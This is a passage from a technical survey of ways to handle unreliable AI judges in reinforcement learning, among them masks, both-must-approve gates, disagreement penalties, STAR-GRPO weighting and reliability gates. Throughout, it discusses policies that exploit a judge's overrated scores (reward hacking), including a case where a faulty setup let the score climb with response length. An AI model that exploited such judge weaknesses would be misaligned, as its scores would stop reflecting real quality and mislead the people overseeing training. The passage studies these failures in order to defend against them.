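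DeepSeek applied the rubric correctly both times, so the mask discarded a usable low score. Masking still did better than averaging, which would have given the bone marrow response a rating of about 3.5. Confidence weighting could not have fixed that, because GPT-4o-mini's expected rating of 4.99 reflects almost no uncertainty and gives it a weight of at least 0.96. But two examples are too few to conclude that the stricter judge is usually right. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, no single model reliably matched the human verdict on disputed cases.

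A steady difference in strictness between judges can also trigger the mask, even when neither has ranked the responses wrongly. Suppose one judge usually rates responses one point higher than the other. This difference cancels out of the advantages but still counts toward the 1.2-point threshold. The mask then removes a response if the difference grows by more than 0.2 points, whereas a shift in the other direction has to exceed 2.2 points. Subtracting the usual difference before computing the gap would correct for this.

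### Paying only when both judges approve

Another gate settles every dispute in favour of the stricter judge. For a student project at Stanford University, Budianu and Bejar, in *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, proposed counting a response as a success only if both a noisy rule-based check and a language-model judge pass it. If the first has a false-positive rate of p, the second has a rate of q and their errors are independent, both accept a bad response with probability pq. Two rates of 10% thus become 1%. With a correlation of ρ between the errors, Budianu and Bejar give the rate as:

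false-positive rate = ρ × p + (1 − ρ) × p × q

At a correlation of 0.5, the rate in the example is 5.5%, and at a correlation of 1 the second judge adds nothing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) notes that requiring n independent checks to pass cuts the false-positive rate from p to pⁿ, while accepting a response that passes any one of them reduces the false-negative rate in the same way.

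False negatives increase, however. If each judge also independently rejects 10% of good responses, together they reject 19%. J is then 1 − 0.01 − 0.19, or 0.80, the same as with one judge. Whether the tradeoff helps depends on how hard the prompt is. The table uses the earlier formula, J/σ, for the gap between the average advantages of good and bad responses in a large group.

| Share of responses that are good | One judge | Both must approve | Perfect judge |
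|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.31 | 3.67 | 4.59 |
| 50% | 1.60 | 1.63 | 2.00 |
| 95% | 2.31 | 1.90 | 4.59 |

On hard prompts, where false positives would otherwise outnumber real successes, the gate helps a great deal. On easy prompts it weakens the signal.

False positives were a particular concern for Budianu and Bejar because their training method, MaxRL, gives a single success among 16 responses an advantage of 15, compared with 3.9 under GRPO. They replayed recorded responses to arithmetic puzzles, flipped 10% of the correct verdicts at random and calculated how much of the weight in the policy update went to false positives. The share was 30.8% without the gate and 12.4% when the gate used a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judge, which by itself accepted 25.5% of wrong answers. Among prompts with no correct response, the gate reduced the share that gained at least one false success from 80% to 31%.

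The replay didn't train a policy, and it may have overstated how well the gate works in practice. The flips were random, so they coincided with the judge's mistakes no more often than chance. Hossain and colleagues found that real judges share many mistakes. The only training with the gate was on a toy problem with 48 prompts and 12 possible answers to each. The gate raised accuracy from 0.455 to 0.591 when 10% of verdicts were flipped, but lowered it from 0.665 to 0.641 when none were.

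Real judges show the same trade-off between the two kinds of error. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) had six open-weight models review 492 database queries and tested every possible panel of these models. A panel accepted a query only if every member approved it. The best single judge had a J just under 0.4, and the best pairs and trios did only slightly better. Panels of four or five let through few wrong queries, but they rejected many more correct ones. Results depended on which models were on the panel as well as how many.

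### How dropping responses changes what the policy learns

The both-must-approve gate treats a disputed response as a failure, so training makes that response less likely. RaRE's mask neither encourages nor discourages it. The gate therefore works better when a policy has learned to exploit one of the two judges, because it discourages that behavior, while the mask only stops rewarding it. But if the stricter judge wrongly rejects a good response, the gate discourages that response.

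Even the mask can change what the policy learns from the rest of the group. In Yue and Vance's question-answering task, "I don't know" earns half as much as an accepted answer. Suppose the policy gives four right answers, two wrong ones and two "I don't know" replies, and one of two judges rejects all the right answers.

| Response | Advantage with correct rewards | With the mask | When both must approve |
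|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer (four) | 0.90 | 0 | −0.58 |
| "I don't know" (two) | −0.30 | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| Wrong answer (two) | −1.51 | −1.41 | −0.58 |

Both gates reinforce "I don't know," although the policy can usually answer correctly. The mask does so because it leaves only wrong answers to compare it with. A few such groups might be enough to matter. In one of Yue and Vance's experiments, rejecting four of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states raised Llama's refusal rate for such capitals from 31% to 85%. They tested rejected answers rather than masked ones, so a mask could have a weaker effect.

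Dropping the disputed responses may also remove the most difficult or unusual ones. In work with human annotators, *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) describes a long-standing practice of excluding items on which annotators disagree because the disagreement is taken as a sign that the items are hard. The practice assumes that each item has one true label, obscured by the disagreement. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, argue that some disagreements are systematic and worth keeping, such as when annotators from different backgrounds interpret an item differently. Their statistical model removes careless labels but preserves these differences, and on synthetic data it recovered the true labels better than methods that treat all disagreement as error. Two judges might likewise differ over how cautious medical advice should be, and dropping the responses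 they disagree on would keep the policy from learning either standard from them.

Some evidence goes against the worry about hard cases. *PADMÉ* (2026), which presents a method for building tests of AI evaluators, used two language-model judges to filter pairs of examples. Three people then rated how certain they felt about each of 150 pairs. They were not significantly more certain about the pairs that either judge kept than about those it removed. But the sample was small, and the filter chose test data rather than training responses.

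Budianu and Bejar saw a clearer selection effect with a filter that used the policy's own probabilities instead of a second judge. In each group, it dropped the success that the policy was least likely to produce and the failure that it was most likely to produce, because they assumed these were the most likely scoring errors. They trained a small Qwen policy with 10% of verdicts flipped. Adding the filter to a schedule that gave less weight to prompts with few successes raised the accuracy of single answers from 0.419 to 0.470. But the share of puzzles that the policy solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 0.760 to 0.700, because some of the discarded successes were correct answers that the policy rarely produced. Each figure comes from one run.

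One way to limit such distortions is to filter right and wrong responses separately. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) does this for mathematics, where an answer check scores the result and a judge scores the reasoning steps. It selects responses on which the two scores are consistent and balances the numbers of right and wrong responses it keeps, so that the filter doesn't remove nearly all of either kind. The method requires an answer key, so it can't be applied directly to tasks that only a judge can score.

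Dropping responses also wastes computation, because the policy still generates them and both judges still score them. Liu and colleagues tried storing the masked responses and using them 10, 20 or 50 steps later. They scored each one by how much its probability under the policy had changed, without asking the judges again. With LoRA and the Gemini–DeepSeek pair, this lowered the HealthBench score from 0.295 to between 0.248 and 0.284. A third judge or a human might still have extracted something useful from those responses.

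Dropping a response may do the most harm when the judge that gave the low rating is right. If a response recommends a dangerous dose and only one judge marks it down, the ratings might be 5 and 1. The mask then sets the advantage to zero, so training never discourages the dangerous advice, however often the policy gives it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend a separate audit of policies trained with several judges, particularly for medical use. One warning sign in their HealthBench results is that RaRE scored 3.4 points below the untrained policy on 132 prompts about emergencies. The mask can't be the whole cause, because all five policies trained by single judges also got worse on these prompts, but the policy trained by DeepSeek alone lost only 1.1 points.

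A designer could withhold the reward whenever either judge objects on a safety criterion, but still mask responses when the judges disagree about quality. The policy would then learn to avoid responses that either judge considers dangerous. But if one judge raises false alarms about a whole subject, the policy may learn to avoid that subject too.

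## Reducing the weight of doubtful scores

A mask treats responses just below and just above its threshold very differently, even though they are almost equally doubtful. Down-weighting avoids this jump by reducing a score's effect gradually as the doubt about it grows. Some methods lower the reward of a doubtful response, which can push the policy away from it, while others lower the response's influence on the update so that it barely changes the policy.

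### Lower reward or lower influence

Suppose two judges score four responses from 0 to 1. Both judges give the first response 0.7. They give the second 1.0 and 0.4, which also averages 0.7, and both give each of the other two 0.5. The table compares three ways of turning these scores into advantages.

| Response | Scores | Mean score | Lower score | Mean score, with a weight of 0.2 on the disputed response |
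|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 0.7, 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Disputed | 1.0, 0.4 | 1.00 | −1.15 | 0.20 |
| Other two | 0.5, 0.5 | −1.00 | −0.23 | −1.00 |

Using the lower score makes the disputed response the worst of the four, so training discourages it. That response then has most of the negative advantage, so training barely discourages the two responses that both judges rated 0.5. If the disputed response is instead given a weight of 0.2, it still becomes slightly more likely and the other advantages stay the same.

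Lowering the reward and lowering the weight have opposite effects on a disputed response that scores badly. If the judges give it 0.5 and 0.1, using the lower score discourages it more strongly, while a small weight brings its negative advantage closer to zero. Lowering the reward therefore makes sense if the main danger is undeserved high scores, and lowering the weight makes sense if the score could be wrong in either direction. But a lower weight never changes the sign of an advantage, so if the disputed 1.0 came from an exploit, a weight of 0.2 would still reinforce the exploit, only more slowly.

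### Penalties for disagreement

Methods that lower the reward go back to 2023 and 2024, when researchers trained several reward models and treated disagreement among them as a warning. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, trace three rules for combining the scores to Coste and colleagues:

- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ is a number the designer chooses

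Coste and colleagues found that the second and third rules reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions, but warned that the models in an ensemble can share mistakes. They also found that taking the lowest score could work worse than taking the mean if the ensemble was small or its members' errors were correlated.

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. They treat the reward of a response as a probability distribution and imagine an opponent who shifts probability toward the low rewards. The opponent pays for each shift, and a parameter β sets the price. The reward that remains after the opponent's best move is:

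effective reward = −β × log(average of e^(−reward/β))

As β grows, the opponent can change less and the result approaches the mean, while as β approaches zero, the result approaches the lowest score. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the third rule with λ = 1/(2β).

The third rule can fail badly when the scores are not normally distributed. For example, if eight reward models give a response 0.9 and two give it 0.1, the mean is 0.74.

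| β | Full formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.40 |

At a β of 0.05, the third rule gives a reward far below the lowest score that any model gave.

By default, Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the coefficient of the penalty that keeps the policy close to its reference model. In current GRPO runs, this would often make the penalty for disagreement between judges extreme. With a coefficient of 0.001, which several runs described below use, λ would be 500. A difference of 0.1 between two judges would then lower a response's reward by 2.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hahami and colleagues note that the two coefficients need not be equal. GRPO also divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, a step their derivation leaves out, so the same β would have a different effect in each group.

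The case for penalizing uncertainty is that the policy tends to find whichever responses the judge overrates, which makes reinforcement learning a kind of opponent. Uncertainty alone does not justify a penalty. Hahami and colleagues start from Bayesian assumptions with no opponent and derive the same formula with the signs reversed, so that uncertainty raises the reward.

The variance is also hard to estimate from a few scores. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error of the estimate at 71% for five reward models, and the same formula gives 141% for two judges. Their paper is theoretical and includes no training runs.

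Under GRPO, a disagreement penalty cancels out if the judges disagree equally about every response in a group. If the mean scores are equal but the disagreement varies, the penalty is the only difference between the rewards, and normalization scales it up to the usual size of an advantage, however small λ is. The policy would then learn to write responses that judges agree about, even if they are no better than the others.

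### How STAR-GRPO sets the weights

STAR-GRPO, the method of Tian and colleagues, lowers the influence of a doubtful response and leaves its reward alone. It scores every response twice. The training score is normally the reward, and the second score, called the anchor, serves as a check on it. In the medical experiment described below, the method works as follows:

1. It subtracts the anchor score from the training score and divides the gap by 0.1.
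2. It gives the response a weight of e^(−2 × excess), where the excess is the amount by which the result of step 1 is above 1.645. If there is no excess, the weight is 1.
3. It uses the weights to estimate the centre of the group's rewards and a typical spread.
4. It measures how far each reward lies from the centre and multiplies the result by factors for the reliability of the response and of the whole group.

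A response keeps its full weight up to a gap of about 0.16. The weight then drops to 0.49 at a gap of 0.20 and 0.10 at 0.28. Only overrated responses lose weight, since a response whose anchor score is higher than its training score has no excess. An error that raises both scores equally leaves the weight unchanged, as Theorem 3.1 implies. The cut-off of 1.645 was fixed in advance here, but STAR-GRPO can also calibrate it on trusted responses.

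The estimate of the centre limits the pull of extreme rewards in addition to using the weights. For each response, the method computes:

x = 2 × (reward − centre) / (spread × √effective size)

position = x / √(1 + x²)

The effective size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals the number of responses if all the weights are equal and falls toward 1 if a single response has nearly all the weight. The position always lies between −1 and 1, however extreme the reward. STAR-GRPO chooses the centre at which the positions, multiplied by their weights, add up to zero. The advantage is then:

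advantage = average weight × (own weight / root-mean-square weight) × position

The average weight shrinks the advantages when the scores of a whole group are doubtful. If every weight in a group falls from 1 to 0.5, the centre, the positions and the ratio in brackets stay the same, but the average weight halves and so do the advantages. Multiplying every reward in the group by the same factor would have no such effect, because the factor would cancel out under GRPO. In the medical runs, STAR-GRPO also skips a group if the sum of its weights or its effective size falls below 2.

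All the groups in a batch share the same spread, so a group whose rewards are almost tied gets small advantages, whereas GRPO would scale them up to full size. This protects against judge noise even if every weight is 1, which matters when interpreting the results.

### Weighting before and after normalization

A simpler method would compute ordinary GRPO advantages and then multiply each by its weight, but by then the doubtful score has already shifted the group's average and standard deviation. Tian and colleagues illustrate the problem with a group in which only one reward is nonzero. The table shows their case for eight responses, with a weight of 0.1 for the nonzero reward and 1 for the others.

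| Method | Doubtful response | Each of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without weights | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| Weights applied after normalization | 0.26 | −0.38 |
| Weights used in the mean and standard deviation | 0.84 | −0.12 |
| STAR-GRPO | at most 0.10 | at most 0.014 in size |

Weighting after normalization shrinks the doubtful response's advantage but still discourages the other seven as strongly as before, though nothing distinguishes them from one another. Normalizing with an ordinary weighted mean and standard deviation solves only part of the problem, because the standard deviation shrinks as the doubtful response loses weight, and dividing by it restores some of the lost influence. A tenfold cut in weight therefore reduces the advantages only about threefold. In STAR-GRPO, the limit on each advantage falls in proportion to the weight.

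The order matters even more when the other responses differ in quality. In an earlier example, five responses had true qualities from 0.2 to 0.6, and the judge wrongly gave the worst one a score of 1.0. In the next table, that response has a weight of 0.1, and STAR-GRPO has an assumed shared spread of 0.15.

| True quality | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without weights | 1.82 | −1.08 | −0.66 | −0.25 | 0.17 |
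| Weights applied after normalization | 0.18 | −1.08 | −0.66 | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| Weights used in the mean and standard deviation | 0.39 | −1.17 | −0.46 | 0.26 | 0.98 |
| STAR-GRPO | 0.09 | −0.65 | −0.31 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

If the weights are applied after normalization, training still discourages the second-best response and reinforces the worst one slightly more than the best. Both methods that apply the weights earlier restore the correct signs for the four correctly scored responses and again give the best response the largest advantage. Most of the benefit in this example therefore comes from applying the weights earlier, which a designer could do without STAR-GRPO's more elaborate fit.

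STAR-GRPO limits the advantages and the first update computed from them, but not a whole training run. It also can't undo an exploit that is already dominant. If every response in a group contains the exploit, STAR-GRPO shrinks or skips the group's update, and neither makes the exploit less likely.

### Results of STAR-GRPO

For their medical experiment, Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub-Medical, a set of prompts with rubrics, using 16 responses per prompt. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training score by applying the rubric. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite supplied the anchor, an overall quality score given without seeing the rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no role in training, graded the final policies on HealthBench-Hard.

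| | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the training judge | 0.5640 | 0.5492 |
| Score from the independent judge | 0.2706 | 0.3174 |
| Gap between the two | 0.2935 | 0.2318 |
| Criteria that only the training judge credited | 24.6% | 22.0% |

The policy trained with STAR-GRPO scored higher with the independent judge and slightly lower with the judge used in training. This is consistent with the weights having reduced exploitation, but the training judge's score remained far above the independent judge's.

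It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the weights. The GRPO run also lacked the anchor judge, the shared spread and the limit on extreme rewards. When a call to the training judge failed, GRPO gave the response a reward of zero, while STAR-GRPO left the response out. Running STAR-GRPO with every weight set to 1 would isolate the effect of the weights, and training on the average of the two judges would test whether the anchor is more useful as a check than as part of the reward. Tian and colleagues report neither experiment, and they give no results from repeated runs.

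The gate's strictness probably also changed during training. The average gap between the training and anchor scores ranged from about −0.25 to 0.06 and moved toward zero. A response's gap had to be 0.41 above average to lose any weight when the average was −0.25, but only 0.16 above when the average was near zero. Subtracting the current average from each response's gap would avoid this drift but would hide an exploit that had spread to most responses.

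A second experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the weights. The policy and the reward model numbered their tokens differently, and the faulty set-up passed the policy's token numbers straight to the reward model, which therefore scored a different text from the one the policy had written. With ordinary GRPO, the faulty score rose from −1.9 to 9.6 as responses grew to the maximum length. STAR-GRPO used the score of the correctly converted text as its reward and raised it by 1.78, but ordinary GRPO trained on the same correct score raised it by 3.24, with much shorter responses. The two runs averaged the loss differently, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, switching to the correct score was evidently enough to prevent the exploit. The average weight in the STAR-GRPO run never fell below 0.98, so the gate did little down-weighting.

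### Weighting the criteria of a rubric

A judge may be sure that a response has the required format but unsure whether its tone is sympathetic. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore weights each criterion of a rubric separately. The judge answers the same yes-or-no question worded six ways, and the majority answer becomes the verdict. The number of answers that differ from the majority indicates how doubtful the verdict is.

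To turn this into a weight, the method uses about 2,000 earlier verdicts with known correct labels. For each of these, it measures the distance between the share of "yes" answers and the label, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. For a new verdict, it measures the distance between the share of "yes" answers and the majority verdict. The weight is a conformal p-value, which shows how unusual the new distance is among the earlier ones:

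weight = (1 + number of earlier distances at least as large) / (1 + number of earlier verdicts)

A unanimous verdict has a distance of zero and a weight of 1. If five answers agree and one differs, the distance is 1/6, and only earlier verdicts that were both unanimous and correct have smaller distances. If those made up 80% of the earlier verdicts, the one differing answer cuts the weight to about 0.20. The more accurate the judge was on the earlier verdicts, the more one differing answer lowers the weight.

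The method then divides the weights by their sum. Suppose a response clearly meets four criteria and fails a fifth by a vote of five to one. It scores 0.80 with equal weights, but 4/4.2, or 0.95, if the doubtful criterion has a weight of 0.20. The weighting changes the response's reward but not its influence on training. Unlike a disagreement penalty, doubt can raise the reward as well as lower it. If all five verdicts were equally doubtful, dividing by the sum would make the weights equal, and the response would count as much as one with five unanimous verdicts.

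Pan and colleagues prove that correct verdicts rarely get low weights. The chance that a verdict is both correct and has a weight of α or less is at most α. The guarantee doesn't cover incorrect verdicts, and a wrong verdict gets the full weight if the judge repeats it for all six wordings. The guarantee also requires new verdicts to resemble the earlier ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this may stop being true as training changes the responses, and suggest recalibrating periodically.

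The method beat equal weights with each of three judges on five tests of how often the response people preferred scores highest, with gains of 1.5 to 13.4 points. In an ablation, the six-way vote without the weights accounted for only part of the improvement. The method needs six judge calls per criterion, or 60 calls per response for a rubric with ten criteria.

### A logistic gate

Another way to reduce a score smoothly is to multiply it by a logistic function of reliability. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, use such a gate for mathematics problems with pictures, where a judge may credit sound algebra based on a misread diagram. The policy lists what each step assumes about the picture, for example that a radius is 2. A separate model extracts facts from the picture, and the software rates from 0 to 1 how well they support each assumption. The reliability of the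 whole solution is roughly the geometric mean of these ratings. The gate is:

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−steepness × (reliability − threshold)))

When the geometric mean equals the threshold, g is 0.5. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the steepness is 10. If three assumptions are rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, their geometric mean is 0.20 and g is 0.05. If all three are rated 0.9, g is 0.98. One badly misread fact is therefore enough to remove most of the score from every step that depends on the picture, even steps that used other facts. Steps that don't depend on the picture keep their scores.

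The judge scores each step from −1 (wrong) to 1 (right), so multiplying a score by a small weight g moves it toward 0, which is neutral. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same multiplication would penalize the step, because 0 would mean wrong. Under GRPO, even a neutral score can act as a penalty if the other responses score well.

Wang and colleagues used the gate to choose the best of eight answers, not to train a policy. Choosing this way raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 8.8 to 9.8 points over a single answer from the same model, for models of three sizes. VisualPRM, an earlier reward model, raised it by 6.3 to 8.9 points. The comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect, because the two systems also used different judges.

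Wang and colleagues' tests on single steps can't isolate the effect of the weighting either. Adding the method to six existing judges that answer only "right" or "wrong" improved the overall accuracy measure for all of them. But these judges also received the extracted facts, and multiplying a score of 1 or −1 by a positive weight does not change its sign. If the dividing line between right and wrong steps is zero, the facts must account for the whole improvement.

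### Soft weights compared with hard removal

A small weight should be better than none if errors are random, because a doubtful score still carries some information. But if the policy can exploit an error, removing (masking) the score is safer, because any remaining weight keeps reinforcing the error. The choice makes little difference when the weighting rule is steep. In the medical experiment, STAR-GRPO's weight fell from 1 to 0.1 as the gap widened by 0.12, which is close to masking. Tian and colleagues define a version with a true mask but don't test it.

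Pan and colleagues compared the two approaches in training. They trained Qwen3 8B and GLM 4 9B for 150 steps on 2,000 prompts. The judge for each was a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. Two of the methods used the same six answers as the soft weights but dropped doubtful criteria entirely, one with a single cut-off and the other with a separate cut-off for each level of agreement. The table shows the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended prompts, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond.

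| Treatment of doubtful criteria | Qwen3: Arena-Hard | Qwen3: GPQA | GLM 4: Arena-Hard | GLM 4: GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 61.9 | 55.1 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| Removal, one cut-off | 68.4 | 60.1 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Removal, several cut-offs | 69.8 | 62.6 | 42.4 | 43.4 |
| Soft weights | 76.5 | 65.7 | 48.7 | 50.0 |

Soft weights did best in all four columns, but removal also brought large gains over equal weights. On the 198 GPQA questions, soft weights beat the better form of removal by about six questions for Qwen3 and 13 for GLM 4. Pan and colleagues don't report how much results vary between repeated runs, and they tried only one error level, 10%, for the removal methods. A different level might have narrowed the gap.

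*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) covers training on mathematics questions without an answer key. It builds on a method that samples 64 responses to a question, treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the responses that gave it. If most responses contain the same mistake, this method reinforces the mistake. Liao and colleagues therefore added a verifier, a language model that turns each response's reasoning into a short program and runs it. A response passes if the program's output matches its answer. Passing responses get extra votes, and the rest keep one vote each.

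Gupta and Joshi report that only 25% to 39% of the responses the verifier passed were correct. Giving extra votes to the responses that passed still beat ordinary majority voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but counting only those responses made the results worse.

Suppose seven of ten responses give the right answer, the other three give three different wrong ones, and the verifier passes only one response, which is wrong. Counting only that response would make its answer the label, and the seven right responses would get no reward. If the passing response instead gets three votes and every other response gets one, the right answer wins by seven votes to three. Even a verifier with 30% precision can be useful on harder questions. If only 10% of responses are right, a response that passes is three times as likely to be right as an average one.

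All 15 changes from extra votes were gains, ranging from 0.6 to 5.0 percentage points. Many were small compared with the variation between repeated evaluations, and their shared direction is more convincing than any one of them. However, this method's weights affect only the choice of label. Every response that gave the winning answer gets a reward of 1, whether that answer won by one vote or by sixty, so a doubtful label influences the policy as much as a certain one.

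## Switching a whole judge or reward term on and off during training

When a judge becomes unreliable on most of the policy's responses, weighting its scores one response at a time does little good. A gate can instead reduce the judge's entire reward for part of training. The gate needs only the judge's average reliability over many responses, which a designer can estimate without knowing which individual scores are wrong.

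### Weighting a reward by how well it predicts success

The gate in *From Outcomes to Steps* works this way, returning to ordinary training when its predictor of task success is unreliable. Liu and colleagues train agents on long tasks, such as buying a product that meets a list of requirements in a simulated web shop. Their method, SCALE, starts from an ordinary advantage based on predicted future reward. At every step, the predictor of task success estimates how likely the agent is to complete the task. A step gets extra credit if it raises this estimate and loses credit if it lowers it. For example, a search that raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.6 gets 0.2, plus a discounted share of later changes.

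This credit is useful only if the predictor is accurate. SCALE therefore compares the predictions for each new batch with the outcomes, before it trains the predictor on them. The outcome is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it fails:

Brier score = average of (predicted probability − outcome)²

explained variance = 1 − variance of (outcome − predicted probability) / variance of the outcomes

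A constant guess equal to the batch's success rate, s, has a Brier score of s × (1 − s). With each factor limited to the range from 0 to 1, the gate and the advantage are:

g = (1 − Brier score / (s × (1 − s))) × explained variance

advantage = ordinary advantage + weight × g × success credit

Suppose half the tasks succeed, which gives the constant guess a Brier score of 0.25, and suppose the predictor's score is 0.15. If its predictions are right on average, both factors are 0.4 and g is 0.16. If every prediction were 0.2 higher, the explained variance would still be 0.4, but the Brier score would rise to 0.19 and g would fall to 0.10.

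A low g doesn't always mean the predictor is bad. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.8 at half of the steps and 0.2 at the rest. A predictor that gives exactly these probabilities has a Brier score of 0.16 and a g of only 0.13, because the outcomes themselves are uncertain. The gate can also close because the policy has improved, which can happen with a fixed kappa threshold too. When 97% of tasks succeed, the constant guess already has a Brier score of 0.03, which is hard to beat. Liu and colleagues don't claim that their product is the best rule.

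They tested the gate by training Qwen3-8B on BFCL-v4, a test of calling software functions, and AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Success credit | BFCL-v4 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 46.25 | 43.97 |
| On, without the gate | 48.00 | 45.83 |
| Gated by the Brier score only | 49.25 | 47.04 |
| Gated by explained variance only | 50.00 | 47.81 |
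| Gated by both | 51.75 | 49.12 |

The gate accounted for about two thirds of the success credit's benefit. However, g is never more than 1, so removing the gate also increased the credit's average weight. A smaller constant weight might have achieved some of the same gain, but Liu and colleagues don't report a run with one. They also don't report how much these scores vary between repeated runs.

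SCALE measures reliability against real outcomes and involves no judges, so its success is not evidence about whether gates based on agreement work. Its formula would work for a judge that predicts a checkable result, but tasks with checkable results need a judge least. A designer could add some prompts that have answer keys to the training data and measure the judge's reliability on those. The result might not carry over to other prompts, since a judge that recognizes correct algebra can still be poor at recognizing a tactful letter.

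*Correct Is Not Enough* offers a comparison that does involve a judge. A policy called the planner writes out its reasoning, and a second model, the executor, uses that reasoning to write a program. The executor never changes during training. A trained reward model rates the reasoning from 0 to 1, and the method multiplies this rating by the uplift, which is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it:

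reward = 0.5 × test result + 0.5 × rating × uplift

With a Qwen2.5-7B planner, 52.28% of the programs passed their tests after training on test results alone. Adding the rating without the uplift gave 51.55%, and the full formula gave 54.89%. The rating therefore helped only when a measured outcome controlled it. The drop from 52.28% to 51.55% may be chance, since it is only about nine of 1,228 test results.

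Unlike SCALE's gate, the uplift acts on each response separately and can be negative. A plan that reads well but misleads the executor therefore loses reward, and it loses more if its rating is higher.

### Revising the weights of several judges

A run with several judges can shift weight from one to another. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EmoReward*, train a model that generates videos of people expressing emotions. Seven scorers rate features such as facial movement, body language and smoothness of motion, and their weighted average is the emotion reward. It makes up half of the total reward. The other half comes from VideoAlign, a reward model for general video quality. Before averaging, each scorer gets the weight:

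weight = base weight × multiplier × g

The multipliers stay fixed during a run, while g changes from video to video. After a run, the software measures how closely each scorer's ratings correlated with VideoAlign's and sets the multipliers for the next run:

multiplier = e^((scorer's correlation − average correlation) / 0.5)

The exponent is limited to the range −1 to 1, so a multiplier is always between 0.37 and 2.72 and never switches a scorer off. The table shows results from 3,232 scored videos.

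| Scorer | Correlation with VideoAlign | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the prompt | 0.43 | 1.83 |
| Smoothness of motion | 0.33 | 1.51 |
| Two scorers that read emotion | 0.07 and 0.05 | 0.90 and 0.85 |
| Three scorers stuck at 0.5 | 0 | 0.78 |

VideoAlign is a questionable standard because it doesn't measure emotion. The two scorers that do measure emotion lost weight, while smoothness of motion gained weight. The scorer for the match with the prompt uses part of VideoAlign's output, which partly explains its high correlation with VideoAlign, as Zheng and colleagues point out. The new multipliers therefore make the emotion reward more like the general reward, which already supplies the other half of the total reward.

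EmoReward also has a gate, g, that responds to disagreement during training. When the two emotion scorers differ by more than 0.20 on a video, g falls, though never below 0.35, and reduces the weight of every scorer except the one for motion. EmoReward then divides the weights by their sum, which restores the emotion reward to its full half of the total but gives motion a larger share of that half. If four scorers were active with equal weights, disagreement about a character's emotion would raise the share for smooth movement from 25% to as much as 49%.

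Training with the whole system worked better than training with the usual video reward. With one of the three training algorithms, a separate model matched 67.4% of the videos to the intended emotion rather than its opposite, compared with 61.7% for the usual reward and 65.5% for the untrained model. Eighteen people rated the emotional expression as good in 60.0% of their judgments, up from 53.0% with the usual reward. But the system adds the emotion scorers, gates and multipliers together, so these comparisons can't separate their effects.

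The evidence for the multipliers alone is weak. Zheng and colleagues compared them with fixed weights on recorded scores, under 27 combinations of settings. The multipliers beat fixed weights on the final stretch of data in 23 combinations, but did not beat them on average across all stretches in any combination.

None of the experiments on these three methods compares leaving a judge's reward on with switching it off when judges disagree. EmoReward is the only one of the three that reacts to disagreement between scorers during training, and it redistributes weight without switching any reward off.

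### What remains when a reward is off

If a run also has a rule-based reward, the policy can keep learning from it, but perhaps on only a small share of the prompts. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* describes a model that predicts from peer reviews whether a conference accepted a paper. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model's eight responses were all correct for 69.5% of the training examples and all wrong for 8.6%, so a right-or-wrong reward could teach the policy something from only the remaining 21.9%. On three datasets, filtering out the examples whose responses were all correct or all wrong let training reach its peak accuracy three to five times faster.

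Adding a judge's reward to this method mainly raised the judge's own scores, with no clear gain in accuracy, so switching the judge off would have done little harm. It would do more harm on a task where the rule checks only format and the judge supplies nearly all the information about quality.

When the reward combines scores from several judges, the gate can switch one off and leave the others to provide the reward. It should then switch that judge off for a whole group of responses at once. Suppose one judge gives two equally good responses 0.8 and a stricter judge gives both 0.4, so each averages 0.6. If the gate drops the stricter judge for only one response, that response's reward rises to 0.8 and it gets a higher advantage than the other, even though they are equally good. EmoReward risks this error because it sets g separately for each video. Dropping the stricter judge for the whole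 group would give both responses 0.8 and keep their advantages equal.

If the judge is the only source of reward for some prompts, switching it off stops learning on them, apart from any penalty that pulls the policy back toward a reference model. In a run that mixes mathematics with open-ended writing and uses the judge only for writing, the remaining reward would come from mathematics. The policy might then get worse at writing, even if all the discarded scores were inaccurate. A designer could avoid this by pausing the whole run until a better judge is available.

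### Judges that switch themselves off

If an added judge score is the same for a whole group, it cancels out, and the judge is in effect switched off. *Correct Is Not Enough* came close to this when it replaced the trained reward model with a prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gave the top rating to 573 of 600 reasoning samples.

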